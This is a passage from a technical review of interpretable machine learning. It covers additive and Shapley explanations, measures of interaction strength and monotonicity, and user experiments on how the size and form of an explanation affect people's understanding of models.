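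An equal division can also hide an effect completely. Hiabu and colleagues consider the function x₁ + x₂ + 2x₁x₂ with standardized features that correlate at 0.3. For a person with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −0.7, the Shapley value of the first feature is 0, as if it had no effect, because its main effect of 0.4 is canceled by its half of the interaction, −0.4. They recommend reporting the interactions separately, which makes the explanation fuller but also longer and non-additive.

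When a researcher compares a case with a single reference case instead of a whole population, the Shapley values also depend on the reference case chosen. For x₁ = x₂ = 1, the output of f = x₁ + 2x₁x₂ is 3. The Shapley value of x₁ is 2 with (0, 0) as the reference and 1 with (0, −1), though the output is 0 at both references. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) concludes that every attribution method makes assumptions, and it proposes a checklist for reporting them. It cites a study of six attribution methods in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

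Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, measured how well additive curves reproduce real models. For four types of model on 13 datasets, they read each feature's effect from its curve, added up the effects and compared the total with the model's output on new cases. Summed partial dependence curves accounted for 70 percent of the variance in the models' outputs on average, and curves made from averaged Shapley values accounted for 80 percent.

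Selbæk and Hammer also proved that summed partial dependence curves are the best additive summary when features are independent. In all five simulated settings with independent features, Shapley curves did slightly worse than partial dependence. Shapley curves did better on 12 of the 13 real datasets, where features depend on one another. Much of the difference came from the scale of the curves. When they multiplied each curve by a fitted number, partial dependence rose to 81 percent and Shapley curves to 82 percent.

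These figures measure fidelity, not ease of use. Tan and colleagues found that explanations explicitly modelling interactions tended to be more accurate than additive ones, but the practitioners in their study of a bike-demand model used the additive ones more successfully.

### Interaction strength and main-effect complexity

Molnar and colleagues propose three measures that apply to any model, even if a researcher can only query it. The first is the number of features the model uses. To count them, a program replaces each feature's value in a sample of cases and checks whether any output changes. On small decision trees, the count was off by 0.28 features on average with 10 sampled cases but was exact with 500.

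The second measure, interaction strength, is the share of the model's variance that the main effects miss:

interaction strength = Σ(f(x) − main-effect model(x))² / Σ(f(x) − average output)².

Interaction strength is 0 for an additive model and 4/7 for the example f = x₁ + 2x₁x₂. Molnar and colleagues estimate the main effects with accumulated local effects instead of partial dependence. This method divides a feature's range into narrow intervals. For the cases in each interval, it changes the feature's value from the lower edge to the upper edge and averages the change in output. It then sums these averages along the range. Because it moves each case only a short distance, it largely avoids combinations of features that never occur.

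Interaction strength is a single number for the whole model, so it doesn't identify which features interact. *Statistical inference using machine learning and classical techniques* (2023) points out that Friedman's H-statistic can, by measuring the interaction either between two given features or between one feature and all the others. Interaction strength also depends on how well the main effects have been chosen. Selbæk and Hammer show that when features are dependent, additive explanations can reproduce a larger share of the variance than partial dependence curves do. Another method did so in 48 percent of their comparisons on real data.

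The third measure, main-effect complexity, describes the shape of the curves. A program approximates each curve with straight segments, adding segments until they account for 95 percent of the curve's variance. A curve's score is the number of segments, plus the number of segments that slope, minus one. A straight line scores 1. A curve that falls steeply over the first three years in a job and then stays flat scores 2. The model's score is an average over features, with more weight on curves that vary more.

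Main-effect complexity doesn't measure monotonicity. A V-shaped curve and a curve that rises slowly and then steeply both have two sloping segments and score 3, but a reader can summarize only the rising curve as "more of this, more risk". Counting each curve's peaks and troughs would distinguish them.

Molnar and colleagues applied the measures to several models that predict the age of abalone, a shellfish, from its size and weight:

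| Model | Features used | Interaction strength | Main-effect complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model | 8 | 0.00 | 1.0 |
| Support vector machine | 8 | 0.12 | 1.0 |
| Random forest | 8 | 0.30 | 1.7 |
| Decision tree of depth 2 | 1 | 0.02 | 3.0 |

A random forest averages the outputs of many decision trees, and a support vector machine compares each case with stored examples. Since the two models predicted about equally well, Molnar and colleagues might prefer the support vector machine for its straight-line main effects and weaker interactions.

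The decision tree gets the worst score for main-effect complexity, although a reader needs to answer at most two questions to use it. Its output is a staircase with up to four flat steps, which scores 3. The tree uses only one feature, so it can't have interactions, and its interaction strength of 0.02 must be an error in approximating the staircase. Molnar and colleagues acknowledge that their measures ignore a model's structure, such as whether someone could draw it as a tree. The scores therefore indicate how well a set of curves would summarize a model, and may be of little use for judging a model that people read in another form.

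### The share of non-monotone features

Schneider and colleagues use three measures: the share of features the model uses, the share of feature pairs that interact, and the share of features whose effect is non-monotone. A feature counts as non-monotone if raising it increases the output in at least one case and decreases it in at least one other. If one feature interacts with a second and the second with a third, they also count the first and third as interacting, so the three features contribute three interacting pairs instead of two.

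These shares record whether something happens at all, while interaction strength records how much it matters. The difference is clear if the interaction in the example becomes 2,000 times weaker:

| Measure | x₁ + 2x₁x₂ | x₁ + 0.001x₁x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Share of features used | 1 | 1 |
| Share of pairs interacting | 1 | 1 |
| Share of features non-monotone | 1 | 1/2 |
| Interaction strength | 0.57 | Below 0.000001 |
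| Main-effect complexity | 1 | 1 |

An additive explanation is almost perfect for the second function, even though its share of interacting pairs is the highest possible. The first function has the lowest possible main-effect complexity because the interaction doesn't appear in the curves. Of these measures, only interaction strength shows that two curves are nearly enough to describe the second function but not the first.

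Monotonicity is hard to measure because it has to hold in every possible case, so tests on a sample can disprove it but can't prove it. If a model's output falls as credit use rises for only one applicant in 10,000, a test on 1,000 random applicants would miss this about 90 percent of the time. Examining the model's formula can also be difficult. Gupta and colleagues note that this requires checking whether the slope is ever negative for a polynomial, and comparing all pairs of leaves for a large decision tree.

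Schneider and colleagues determine the share of non-monotone features from the settings used in training rather than estimating it. A feature counts as monotone only if the training software guaranteed that its effect was monotone. They reason that people who need monotonicity usually need a guarantee. A feature counted as monotone is therefore reliably so, but one counted as non-monotone may also have a monotone effect. An unconstrained model whose effects all happen to be monotone gets the worst possible score on the features it uses, so a difference between two models may reflect the software's options rather than the models' behavior.

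### Building monotone models

A researcher who wants to guarantee monotonicity can choose a type of model that makes it easy to check. Gupta and colleagues use lookup tables that store the model's output at the points of a grid and interpolate between them. The model is monotone in a feature exactly when no stored value falls as that feature moves up to the next grid point.

The example f = x₁ + 2x₁x₂ fits in a table with four values:

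| | x₁ = −1 | x₁ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| x₂ = 1 | −3 | 3 |
| x₂ = −1 | 1 | −1 |

Four comparisons are enough to test whether the model is monotone, including for all the cases in between. The top row rises from −3 to 3, but the bottom row falls from 1 to −1, so the model isn't monotone in x₁. As x₂ rises, the value falls from 1 to −3 in the left column but rises from −1 to 3 in the right column, so the model isn't monotone in x₂ either.

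The same comparisons can serve as constraints during training. If the table has to be monotone only in x₁, the best-fitting one has −2.5 and 2.5 in the top row and two 0s in the bottom row. It leaves 11 percent of the original model's variance unexplained, compared with 57 percent for the best additive explanation, because it keeps most of the interaction. If the table has to be monotonically increasing in both features, the best one leaves 43 percent unexplained. Neither table is additive, so a reader still has to consider the two features together.

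Large tables aren't readable. With two grid points per feature, a table for five features has 32 values, and checking that it is monotone in every feature takes 80 comparisons. A table for 16 features, the largest number in the case studies by Gupta and colleagues, has 65,536 values and needs 524,288 comparisons. A computer can check these, but the table is little help to a person who wants to know more than the direction of each effect.

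Monotonicity is easier to impose on an additive model because each curve can be constrained separately. Chen and Zhang use a neural additive model, in which a small neural network produces each curve. They first train it without constraints. If a curve slopes the wrong way at any training case, they add a penalty proportional to the square of the slope, retrain, and raise the penalty until the violations disappear.

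This procedure checks the slopes only at the training cases, so a curve could still dip between them. Other penalty methods have left violations. *Neural Slack Variables for Shape Constraints* (2026) compared methods that encourage monotonicity without guaranteeing it, training each from 100 random starting points on a task with one feature. Only the paper's own method produced a curve without violations in all 100 runs.

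The alternative is to build curves that can't go down. *Physically Constrained Federated Additive Models for O-RAN SLA-Risk Prediction* (2026) uses such curves to estimate the risk that a mobile network will fall short of its promised level of service. Each constrained curve consists of straight segments between 16 fixed points. The rise over each segment is ln(1 + e^θ), where θ is a learned number that can take any value. Because this formula is always positive, the curve always rises. For features with no known direction, the model uses unconstrained neural networks.

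Schneider and colleagues require features that may interact to share the same monotonicity constraint, because an unconstrained feature might reverse the effect of a constrained one. This precaution is not mathematically necessary. For example, when x₂ > −2, the function x₁ + 0.5x₁x₂ always rises with x₁, although increasing x₂ can raise or lower the output.

Models without a monotonicity constraint can have dips even when the real relationship has none. Chen and Zhang simulated outcomes that rise with a count, such as the number of late payments, but by less with each increase. They drew 10,000 cases, averaged the outcomes at each count from 0 to 4, and repeated this 1,000 times. The averages were not monotonic in 1.8 percent of repetitions when the curve was steepest and 21.6 percent when it was flattest. High counts are rare, so their averages are unreliable, and a flexible model can fit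 the resulting dips.

Constraints prevent such dips. If a model already in use has one, an explanation that smooths it out would give the affected applicants a false account of their scores.

### Dependence on the output scale

Whether a model is additive also depends on the scale of its output. Many additive models that predict a probability p add up contributions to the log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), and then convert the sum into a probability. A feature that adds one unit to the log-odds does so whatever the values of the other features, but that unit raises a probability of 50 percent to 73 percent and a probability of 95 percent only to 98 percent. The feature's effect in percentage points therefore depends on the other features, which is the definition of an interaction.

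Suppose a model starts an applicant at a 50 percent risk and adds 1.5 to the log-odds for high credit use and another 1.5 for a recent late payment. Either one alone raises the risk to 82 percent, and both raise it to 95 percent. The late payment therefore adds 32 percentage points for someone with low credit use and 13 for someone with high credit use. If each condition independently applies to half of all applicants, the model's interaction strength is 0 on the log-odds scale and 0.075 on the probability scale.

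A figure for interaction strength is hard to interpret unless the researchers state the scale. Selbæk and Hammer explain classifiers on the probability scale, while Sarpong and Commey define attributions for multiclass classifiers on the scores that the model later converts into probabilities. Contributions in log-odds add up, but few loan applicants know what a log-odds unit is. Percentage points are more familiar, but contributions expressed in them add up only if the method has already divided the interactions among the features.

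A model that is monotonic in log-odds is also monotonic in probability, whereas additivity may hold on only one of these scales. Converting log-odds into a probability never changes which of two applicants has the higher score, so if more late payments raise the predicted risk on one scale, they also raise it on the other.

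## Controlled experiments on the amount of information in an explanation

Researchers have also tested directly whether smaller explanations help people perform a task. In the experiments described here, they recruited paid participants online and varied how many lines, concepts, features, operations or causes the participants saw.

### Lines, new concepts and repeated terms

Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, wrote sets of rules by hand for an imaginary system that recommends meals or medicines to aliens. One line might state that an alien who is calm, or who is nodding while the weather is sunny, should get either spices or vegetables with grains. The rules had the same logic in both settings, but choosing medicines was meant to feel riskier than choosing meals.

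Participants performed three tasks:

- *Simulation*: choose a recommendation that fits the rules.
- *Verification*: check whether a given recommendation fits them.
- *Counterfactual*: decide whether one changed fact about the alien would alter the answer.

The researchers recruited 900 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, and assigned 150 to each of six experiments. They analysed responses from only 367, mainly because they excluded anyone who failed the practice questions. Each remaining person answered 12 or 18 questions. The table shows how much each change added to the time people took to reach a correct answer.

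| Change to the rules | Meals | Medicines |
|---|---|---|
| One more line | +1.0 seconds | +1.2 seconds |
| One more term in each line's recommendation | +1.6 seconds | +2.4 seconds |
| One more new concept | +5.9 seconds | +6.0 seconds |
| Concepts written out in full instead of defined by name | −7.9 seconds | −13.0 seconds |
| One more repetition of each condition | +0.9 seconds, not significant | +1.9 seconds, not significant |

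The paper says extra lines had a significant effect only for meals, but by its own p-values the effect was significant only for medicines. The researchers corrected for the number of tests they ran, and their tables list 66, which puts the threshold at about 0.0008. The p-value for lines was 0.00001 for medicines and 0.003 for meals. The researchers seem to have swapped the two domains in the text. Since the estimates are nearly equal, the error makes little difference to the conclusion that an extra line adds about a second.

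A new concept appears to burden participants six times as much as a new line. Part of this difference may arise because participants had to work through every concept to reach the answer, but could scan the lines for the one that applied and skip the rest.

Lage and colleagues found that people were faster when the rules repeated a concept's full condition each time than when they used a name for it, even though the repetition made the lines longer. They had expected names to help. They suggest that people may have to consult two lines when a concept is named, one that defines it and one that uses it. Each question also concerned a different alien, so participants had little chance to get used to a concept. The finding bears on whether a phrase like "recent payment trouble" makes a bank's letter easier to follow.

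None of these changes had a significant effect on accuracy. Lage and colleagues had told participants to put accuracy before speed, and they think this is why complexity affected response times instead. In their pilot studies, time limits made people much less accurate. People did make more mistakes on counterfactual questions than on simulation questions, and in the experiments on size they also took 14 to 21 seconds longer to answer them.

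Participants' difficulty ratings mostly followed their response times. They rated rules with more lines, terms or concepts as harder to use. However, they were paid per task and earned more per hour by finishing sooner, so they had a reason to dislike anything that slowed them down.

The experiments therefore support limiting length, and limiting new concepts more strictly, when the aim is to save time on tasks that follow a set of rules. They don't support reducing repetition, although some methods of building rule sets try to reduce it by keeping the rules from overlapping.

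### The number of operations

Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) wanted a measure that could apply to any type of model. In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, they counted the operations a computer performs when it runs a model on one case, as a proxy for the work a person would do by hand.

In a decision tree, each question takes three operations: fetching a value, checking whether the path has ended, and comparing the value with a threshold. The final leaf takes two more. A case that reaches its leaf after five questions takes 3 × 5 + 2 = 17 operations, and one that needs ten questions takes 32. Both cases can come from the same tree, so the count measures the work for one case, not the size of the model. In a logistic regression, which adds up weighted features and turns the sum into a probability, the count is the same for every case.

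Slack and colleagues asked 1,000 people to run three models by hand: a decision tree, a logistic regression and a small neural network. The models used two to five meaningless features, called a, b, c and so on. For the regression and the network, participants filled in blanks for each multiplication and sum. Participants then had to give the output for the same case with one value slightly changed. They could look at their earlier calculations but had no blanks to fill in. The analysis covered the 930 people who passed an addition test and said they had really tried.

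| Model | Original case correct | Changed case correct | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77% | 77% | 64% |
| Logistic regression | 64% | 62% | 46% |
| Neural network | 60% | 54% | 36% |
| Guessing | 50% | 50% | 25% |

People did better with trees than with the regression or the network. On the changed case, they did better with the regression than with the network, and their results with the network were no better than chance. On the original case, they did slightly better with the regression than with the network, but the difference was not statistically significant.

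People took longer on models that needed more operations, whichever of the three types they were using, and some spent over half an hour on a network. Accuracy fell clearly with the number of operations only for trees, though Slack and colleagues note that the regression and network models covered a narrower range of operation counts. People struggled with models that took more than 100 operations, but all of these were networks. Because the regression and network counts didn't overlap, it is unclear whether the networks were harder because they needed more operations or because of the kind of calculation.

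The total also gives every operation equal weight, so checking whether −80 is less than −64 counts the same as multiplying −220 by −0.09, which most people find much harder. The total is a reasonable guide to how long a person needs to run a model and, for trees, to how likely they are to get the correct answer. There is less evidence that it works as a common scale for comparing trees with formulas.

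A single proxy for interpretability may not suit every problem, even within one type of model. Lage's *Human-in-the-Loop Interpretability Prior* describes a method that chooses models by testing them on people during the search. The results of these tests tended to favour different proxies on different datasets.

### Two or eight features, visible or hidden

Running a model by hand is rarely a reader's final goal. Someone who uses a model to estimate an apartment's price wants to know what the apartment is worth, and should follow the model when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested how well people do all of these things in four experiments with 3,800 people in total. They preregistered the experiments, recording their hypotheses before collecting the data.

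Every participant saw the same eight facts about each apartment and the same predicted price. The groups differed in whether the model appeared to use two features or all eight, and in whether its coefficients were visible. The visible two-feature formula was

price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000.

The researchers chose apartments for which the two models gave the same prediction after rounding to the nearest $100,000, so any difference between groups on those apartments came from how the models were presented.

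The first experiment had 1,250 participants. They practised on ten apartments and learned their real prices, then moved on to twelve new ones. For each new apartment, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and gave their own estimate of the selling price. The averages below cover the ten new apartments with ordinary layouts.

| Presentation | Error in guessing the model's prediction | Distance of own estimate from the model's | Error in own estimate of the price |
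|---|---|---|---|
| Two features, visible | $132,000 | $155,000 | $233,000 |
| Eight features, visible | $261,000 | $164,000 | $248,000 |
| Two features, hidden | $206,000 | $144,000 | $232,000 |
| Eight features, hidden | $239,000 | $151,000 | $234,000 |
| No model | – | – | $331,000 |

In the first column, the short, visible formula did best. But seeing the formula didn't by itself help people predict the model's output, since the group that saw eight coefficients did worst. They may have found the sum too laborious or the formula puzzling. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues mention that the formula gave a negative weight to the total number of rooms, which people could mistake for an error.

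The second column shows how closely people followed the model. The researchers had predicted that people would follow the visible two-feature formula more closely than the hidden eight-feature one, but found no significant difference. The two-feature formula's average error on these apartments, calculated from the predictions and prices in the paper's appendix, is about $178,000, lower than that of any group. People with a model did much better than people without one, but they would have done even better if they had copied it.

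### Mistakes on unusual apartments

The experiment used the last two apartments to test whether people would correct a serious mistake by the model. The formula adds $350,000 for each bathroom, no matter how few bedrooms there are. For a one-bedroom apartment with two bathrooms and 750 square feet, it predicted $1.19 million, but the real price was $649,000. People who saw the model's coefficients made larger errors on this apartment than people who used the model without seeing them, and people without any model did better than both groups.

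The other apartment was invented, with one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet. Both models priced it at about $1.5 million. People who saw the coefficients stayed closer to this inflated price, by roughly $37,000 as calculated from the analysis of variance in the appendix. The difference is small relative to the price, but the researchers had expected that seeing the formula would help people spot its flaws.

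A second experiment, with 750 people, repeated the first with prices divided by ten, in case New York prices had confused participants from elsewhere. The results were similar. On the three-bathroom apartment, the difference was about $7,000 on a predicted price of about $150,000.

In the third experiment, 1,000 new participants estimated all twelve prices before they saw any model. They could then revise their estimates. The researchers measured the weight of advice, which is how far someone moves towards the model as a share of the distance she could have moved:

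weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |model's prediction − first estimate|.

If someone first estimates $800,000, sees a prediction of $1.2 million and settles on $1 million, the weight is 0.5. This measure separates people who were persuaded by the model from people who already agreed with it. The weights again did not differ significantly between the visible two-feature formula and the hidden eight-feature one. But this time, people who saw coefficients were no worse at correcting the model's mistakes on the unusual apartments.

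### The test of information overload

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues offer two reasons why the harm disappeared in the third experiment. The first is information overload. A display full of numbers may distract people from an odd layout, but people who have already estimated the price themselves have looked at the layout. The second is anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one has just seen. In the first two experiments, people estimated the price while looking at their own guess of the model's prediction. Those who could simulate the formula well had guessed high, which may have pulled their price estimates upwards.

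The fourth experiment did not ask its 800 participants for a guess, which removed the anchor. Everyone saw the two-feature model, with its coefficients either visible or hidden. For two apartments with one bedroom and three bathrooms, half of the participants also saw a red warning that the combination was unusual and that they should take it into consideration.

Without the warning, people who saw coefficients again stayed closer to the inflated predictions for both apartments. With the warning, the difference disappeared for the 726-square-foot apartment (p = 0.996) and was no longer significant for an even more unusual 350-square-foot one (p = 0.10). The warning also lowered estimates overall. Nobody made a guess in this experiment, so anchoring on one can't explain the harm. The effect of the warning fits the idea that people had overlooked the bathrooms.

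But in the earlier experiments, the number of features had no strong effect on how well people corrected mistakes, which is why the researchers kept only the two-feature model for the fourth. If the amount of information was distracting people, eight visible coefficients should have distracted them more than two. The warning also told people to act on what they saw, as well as directing their attention, so someone who had noticed the three bathrooms but assumed that a visible formula dealt with them sensibly would have responded to it too. The experiment shows that a warning can offset the harm but leaves open whether overload caused it.

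The researchers suggest flagging unusual cases, asking people for their own estimate first, and hiding a model's coefficients until someone asks for them. The last suggestion would let anyone check a simple model without showing its coefficients to everyone who needs a price.

### Causal diagrams limited to one decision

A short explanation can still contain the wrong information. In *Less is more*, Kleinberg and Marsh (2023) varied how much of a causal diagram people saw when advising a fictional person. In one question, participants chose the best of four suggestions for Erica, who was raising money online for her cat's dental surgery. The full diagrams on such topics had twelve factors and up to sixteen links. The restricted diagrams showed only the links leading to the answer the researchers had designated as best.

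Each percentage below is the share of answers that matched the designated one. The diagrams in the body-weight experiments came from a larger map of the causes of obesity. The other twelve topics ranged from saving for retirement to choosing a college.

| Topics and participants | No diagram | Full diagram | Restricted diagram | Full diagram, relevant part highlighted | Restricted diagram plus two factors |
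|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Body weight, 263 people | 68% | 68% | 84% | – | – |
| Twelve topics, 300 people | 59% | 60% | 73% | – | – |
| Body weight, 253 people | 65% | 62% | – | 76% | – |
| Twelve topics, 300 people | 66% | 65% | – | 81% | – |
| Twelve topics, 400 people | 54% | 59% | 75% | – | 63% |

The full diagram was never significantly better than no diagram, although it contained everything a person needed. Highlighting the relevant links in orange raised the scores without making the diagram smaller, so size can't be the whole problem. People seem to have had trouble finding the relevant links.

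The last row supports this reading. Adding two factors to a restricted diagram lowered the share of designated answers from 75 to 63 percent, a score not significantly different from that with the full diagram. If anything, the additions should have helped, because they were meant to contradict one of the wrong answers. For instance, the extended diagram for Erica's question showed that public recognition encourages donors, which counts against the wrong answer of keeping donations anonymous.

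The use of designated answers also limits what these scores mean, because a diagram that shows only the path to one answer works partly as a hint. In a separate question about body weight, seeing food advertisements affected diet, which affected weight, and the researchers regarded neither advertisements nor diet as the only correct target. Without a diagram, 1 percent of people chose advertisements. With the full diagram, 12 percent did, and with a restricted diagram that placed advertisements at the start of a three-step chain, 44 percent did. Cutting a diagram down can therefore steer people towards an answer even when it isn't clearly better.

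In a final experiment, 800 people chose how much information they wanted for each question. They chose the restricted diagram 42 percent of the time and scored 80 percent with it. They chose the diagram with two extra factors 23 percent of the time (scoring 77 percent), no diagram 21 percent of the time (65 percent) and the full diagram 14 percent of the time (70 percent). The difference in scores between the restricted diagram and the one with two extra factors was no longer significant. Because people chose for themselves, the scores may partly reflect which people chose each option. The results do suggest that people are poor judges of when they can do without help, since average confidence was highest on topics where people had declined a diagram, and more confident people scored slightly lower overall.

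Kleinberg and Marsh did not preregister these studies, and their diagrams described the world rather than a machine-learning model. The experiments support selecting or highlighting relevant information when someone has one known decision to make, such as a loan applicant who wants to know how to get accepted next year. They don't support doing this for an auditor who doesn't yet know what she is looking for, because nobody could restrict a diagram to suit her.

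### Removing and grouping irrelevant details

Someone must know a decision to select what is relevant to it. In *The Dual Role of Abstracting over the Irrelevant in Symbolic Explanations*, Saribatur, Langer and Schmid (2026) instead defined irrelevance formally, for systems that reason with logical rules. A detail is irrelevant for a set of cases if a program can drop it, or merge it with other details, without changing the outcome in any of them.

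Their example is a rule that a flower has a scent if it has spiky leaves, needs water, and has a head larger than its leaves. A flower needs water if it grows in water or in mud. Two simplifications are possible:

- *Removal*: if every flower in the set has spiky leaves, the explanation can leave the leaves out.
- *Clustering*: since water and mud have the same effect, the explanation can combine them as "water or mud".

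Participants had to learn rules for classifying flowers, mushrooms and cacti. In each domain, they saw two examples that met the rule, with explanations, and then classified six new examples without explanations. One group read full explanations, a second read clustered explanations, a third read explanations with details removed, and a fourth read clustered explanations with details removed. The paper reports 99 participants, but its group sizes of 19, 19, 15 and 44 add up to 97.

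Both groups with clustered explanations classified new cases more accurately than the group with full explanations. Removal alone had no significant effect on accuracy. The group with both changes answered faster than both the group with full explanations and the group with clustering only. The comparison with the clustering-only group isolates the effect of removal, because the two groups differed in nothing else. But the paper reports no significant gain in speed for the removal-only group, which had just 15 people. The overall test for accuracy was also barely significant (p = 0.049), so both results need repeating with larger groups.

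The benefit of clustering may come from added information rather than simplicity. The clustered explanation has fewer distinct categories, but for a flower that grows in water it mentions both water and mud, while the full explanation mentions only water. The reader can use this extra information about the rule when she meets a flower that grows in mud.

Removing conditions is safe here because the researchers used the test cases themselves to determine which conditions were irrelevant. A bank can't do this for future applicants. If all of its current applicants have a permanent address, an explanation could omit that condition and still match every current decision, but mislead a future applicant who doesn't have one.

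The experiment measured what people could learn from an explanation and apply later, which is closer to understanding than looking up an answer in rules that stay on the screen. The results tentatively suggest that, for this task, clustering improves accuracy and removal combined with clustering saves time. Neither change affected how useful people found the explanations or how confident they were in their answers.

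### Conflicting verdicts on the same explanation

Suppose a reader correctly calculates the two-feature formula's price for every apartment and gives the result as her own estimate. She would make no errors on a test of simulation and get the highest possible score on a test of how closely people follow the model. Her average error on the ten ordinary apartments would be about $178,000, lower than that of any group in the experiment. But her estimate for the apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms would be wrong by $541,000.

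The three measures assess different aspects of the same behavior by a participant. Simulation tests whether she knows what the model will do. Reliance measures whether she follows the model's suggestion, which is good when the model is right and bad when it is wrong. To detect an error, she has to consider something the model leaves out, such as how odd it is to have three bathrooms and only one bedroom. She can learn the formula from an explanation without noticing this, and learning it well may even make the model's answer seem more natural.

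Average reliance on a model doesn't show when people rely on it. Two groups may stay equally close to the model on average, even if one follows it equally closely in every case and the other departs from it only when it is wrong. To tell the groups apart, an experiment must include cases where the experimenters know the model is wrong.

Response time and accuracy diverge because people can slow down to avoid mistakes. In the alien experiments, longer rules slowed participants down but didn't make them less accurate, since they could take as long as they needed. A doctor with two minutes per patient can't do this, so the same extra lines might lead her to make more mistakes. Response time is also ambiguous on its own, since someone may answer quickly because an explanation is clear or because she hasn't noticed that anything is odd.

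Reported confidence can also conflict with behaviour and performance. In the first apartment experiment, people who saw the two-feature formula were more confident in the model's predictions than people given the hidden eight-feature model, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but they followed the predictions no more closely. The difference in confidence didn't reappear in the second experiment. With the clustered explanations, performance improved but confidence did not. A researcher who measured only confidence would have missed that improvement and might have concluded that people in the first apartment experiment followed the two-feature model more closely.

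### Limits of online and artificial tests

Controlled experiments gain precision by excluding factors that matter in practice. Lage and colleagues excluded people who failed the practice questions, which removed those who were clicking through for the money, but also anyone who tried and couldn't follow the rules. A bank can't exclude such people from its applicants, and longer explanations may confuse them most. The remaining participants were nearly all from the United States or Canada, and most had a university degree.

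Experiments about fictional aliens prevent people from using prior knowledge, which readers of real explanations use all the time and which can change the result. Kleinberg and Marsh's earlier work with other colleagues found that people made worse decisions with a fairly simple causal diagram than with no diagram when the topic was familiar, but not when it was invented. In their later experiments, highlighting helped people answer questions about body weight but had no significant effect on questions with the same structure about dancing aliens. A test with aliens could therefore overstate or understate how much an explanation helps someone who already has beliefs about credit or illness.

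The participants also had little at stake, since nobody actually bought an apartment, gave money to Erica or took a medicine. Someone whose own loan depends on a letter may read it several times, which would make its length matter less, or may look only for reasons to dispute it. Loan officers and doctors use the same system for months, and a single session can't show whether a named concept that slows people down on the first day saves them time by the hundredth case.

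Shortening an explanation never made it wrong about the cases in these experiments. The alien rules were the imaginary system's actual rules, the two price models agreed on the ordinary apartments, and removing details changed no classification in the set. A bank that cuts an explanation from forty features to three usually has no such guarantee. The experiments measure what readers gain or lose from a shorter explanation that is still accurate. They don't test what happens when shortening also makes the explanation less faithful to the model.

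## User studies of additive explanations

Tan and colleagues ran a user study in which explanations differed in accuracy as well as length. They trained a neural network to predict demand for rental bicycles from 12 features, including the hour, the temperature and the season. They then used additive curves, decision trees, a linear formula or a set of rules to explain the network to people.

### Six explanations of one neural network

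The researchers distilled each explanation from the network's outputs. The errors below are root-mean-square errors, which measure the typical size of a mistake but give large mistakes more weight. The group sizes are calculated from the totals for the study's three stages (24, 14 and 12 people) and the percentages in the paper.

| Explanation | Error in predicting demand | People |
|---|---|---|
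| Five curves, one per feature | 1.07 | 12 |
| Tree of depth 4, same five features | 1.16 | 12 |
| Two curves (hour and temperature) | 1.14 | 7 |
| Tree of depth 2 | 1.30 | 7 |
| Linear formula with two features | 1.54 | 6 |
| Five rules | 1.47 | 6 |

The network's own error was 0.38, so even the best of these explanations predicted demand much less accurately than the network. A tree of depth 6 had an error of 1.0, but its 64 leaves made it too large to read on a page.

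The paper sometimes calls these errors fidelity, but they measure the distance from actual demand, not from the network's outputs. An earlier paper, *Learning Global Additive Explanations for Neural Nets Using Model Distillation* (Tan, Caruana and colleagues, 2018), reported that a full set of curves had an error of 0.98 against actual demand and 0.92 against the network's outputs.

The 50 participants were doctoral students in scientific and technical subjects or college-educated people who had taken a machine-learning course. Each saw one explanation and used it to rank the features by importance, describe how demand depends on the hour, calculate how the prediction changes at 11 o'clock when the temperature rises from 15 to 20 degrees, and look for an error in the data.

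| Result | Five curves | Depth-4 tree | Two curves | Depth-2 tree | Linear formula | Five rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranked the top two features correctly | 75% | 58% | 100% | 86% | 83% | 0% |
| Ranked all five correctly | 45% | 0% | – | – | – | 0% |
| Described the two daily peaks | 75% | 0% | 57% | 0% | 0% | 67% |
| Computed the change correctly | 33% | 25% | 14% | 100% | 83% | 0% |
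| Found the data error | 33% | 8% | – | – | – | 0% |
| Average time in minutes | 11.7 | 17.5 | 7.2 | 6.2 | 5.2 | 14.9 |

People saw patterns best with the curves. The curve for the hour peaks at the morning and evening commutes, and most people who saw the five curves described both peaks. People with the depth-4 tree described demand as rising and then falling, or just as rising. The data error was that demand was lower in spring than in winter, which a reader could see in the curve for the season.

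The small tree was best for computing a change. Its readers follow two branches and subtract one number from the other. Readers of a curve have to estimate two heights from an axis, which is probably why so few of them got the exact answer. The larger tree did not have this advantage.

The linear formula was the quickest to read, and five of its six readers computed the change correctly. But a linear formula has a single weight for the hour, so predicted demand changes by the same amount every hour from midnight to midnight, and the rush-hour pattern is lost. All six readers understood the formula and concluded from it that demand rises with the hour. If people had been tested only on computing the formula's output, it would have ranked among the best explanations in the study.

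The simplest form of explanation depended on the question. The small tree and the formula made one calculation easy, while the curves made it easy to see how demand varies over a day.

The rules did badly on almost everything, but they overlapped, so several could apply to the same case. Tan and colleagues used them because they couldn't find software that produces rules that don't overlap for predicting a number. Two thirds of the readers did notice the rush hour, since it appeared directly in some rules. One rule predicted a demand of 5 at hour 17 on working days.

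### Small groups and favourable questions

With 6 to 12 people per group, some of these differences could easily be due to chance. The paper reports no significance tests, but Fisher's exact test suits small counts and is easy to apply. It gives the probability of a split at least as uneven as the observed one if the explanations made no difference.

Four of 12 people succeeded with the data error using the curves, and one of 12 did using the tree. If the two explanations worked equally well, a difference at least this large would have a probability of 0.32. For ranking all five features, the corresponding probability is about 0.01. The reported 45 percent for that task fits five people out of 11, so one answer seems to be missing. All seven people with the small tree computed a change correctly, compared with one of seven with two curves, and the probability is 0.005. The difference in time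 between the five curves and the larger tree is weak evidence, because times with the tree varied enormously.

The questions also favored people who saw the curves, because Tan and colleagues derived the correct ranking of features partly from the size of the curves, so these people could read the answer directly from them. The most common mistake among people with the depth-4 tree was swapping the two least important features. On a score that gives credit for nearly correct rankings, they did almost as well as people with the curves, at 0.89 compared with 0.94.

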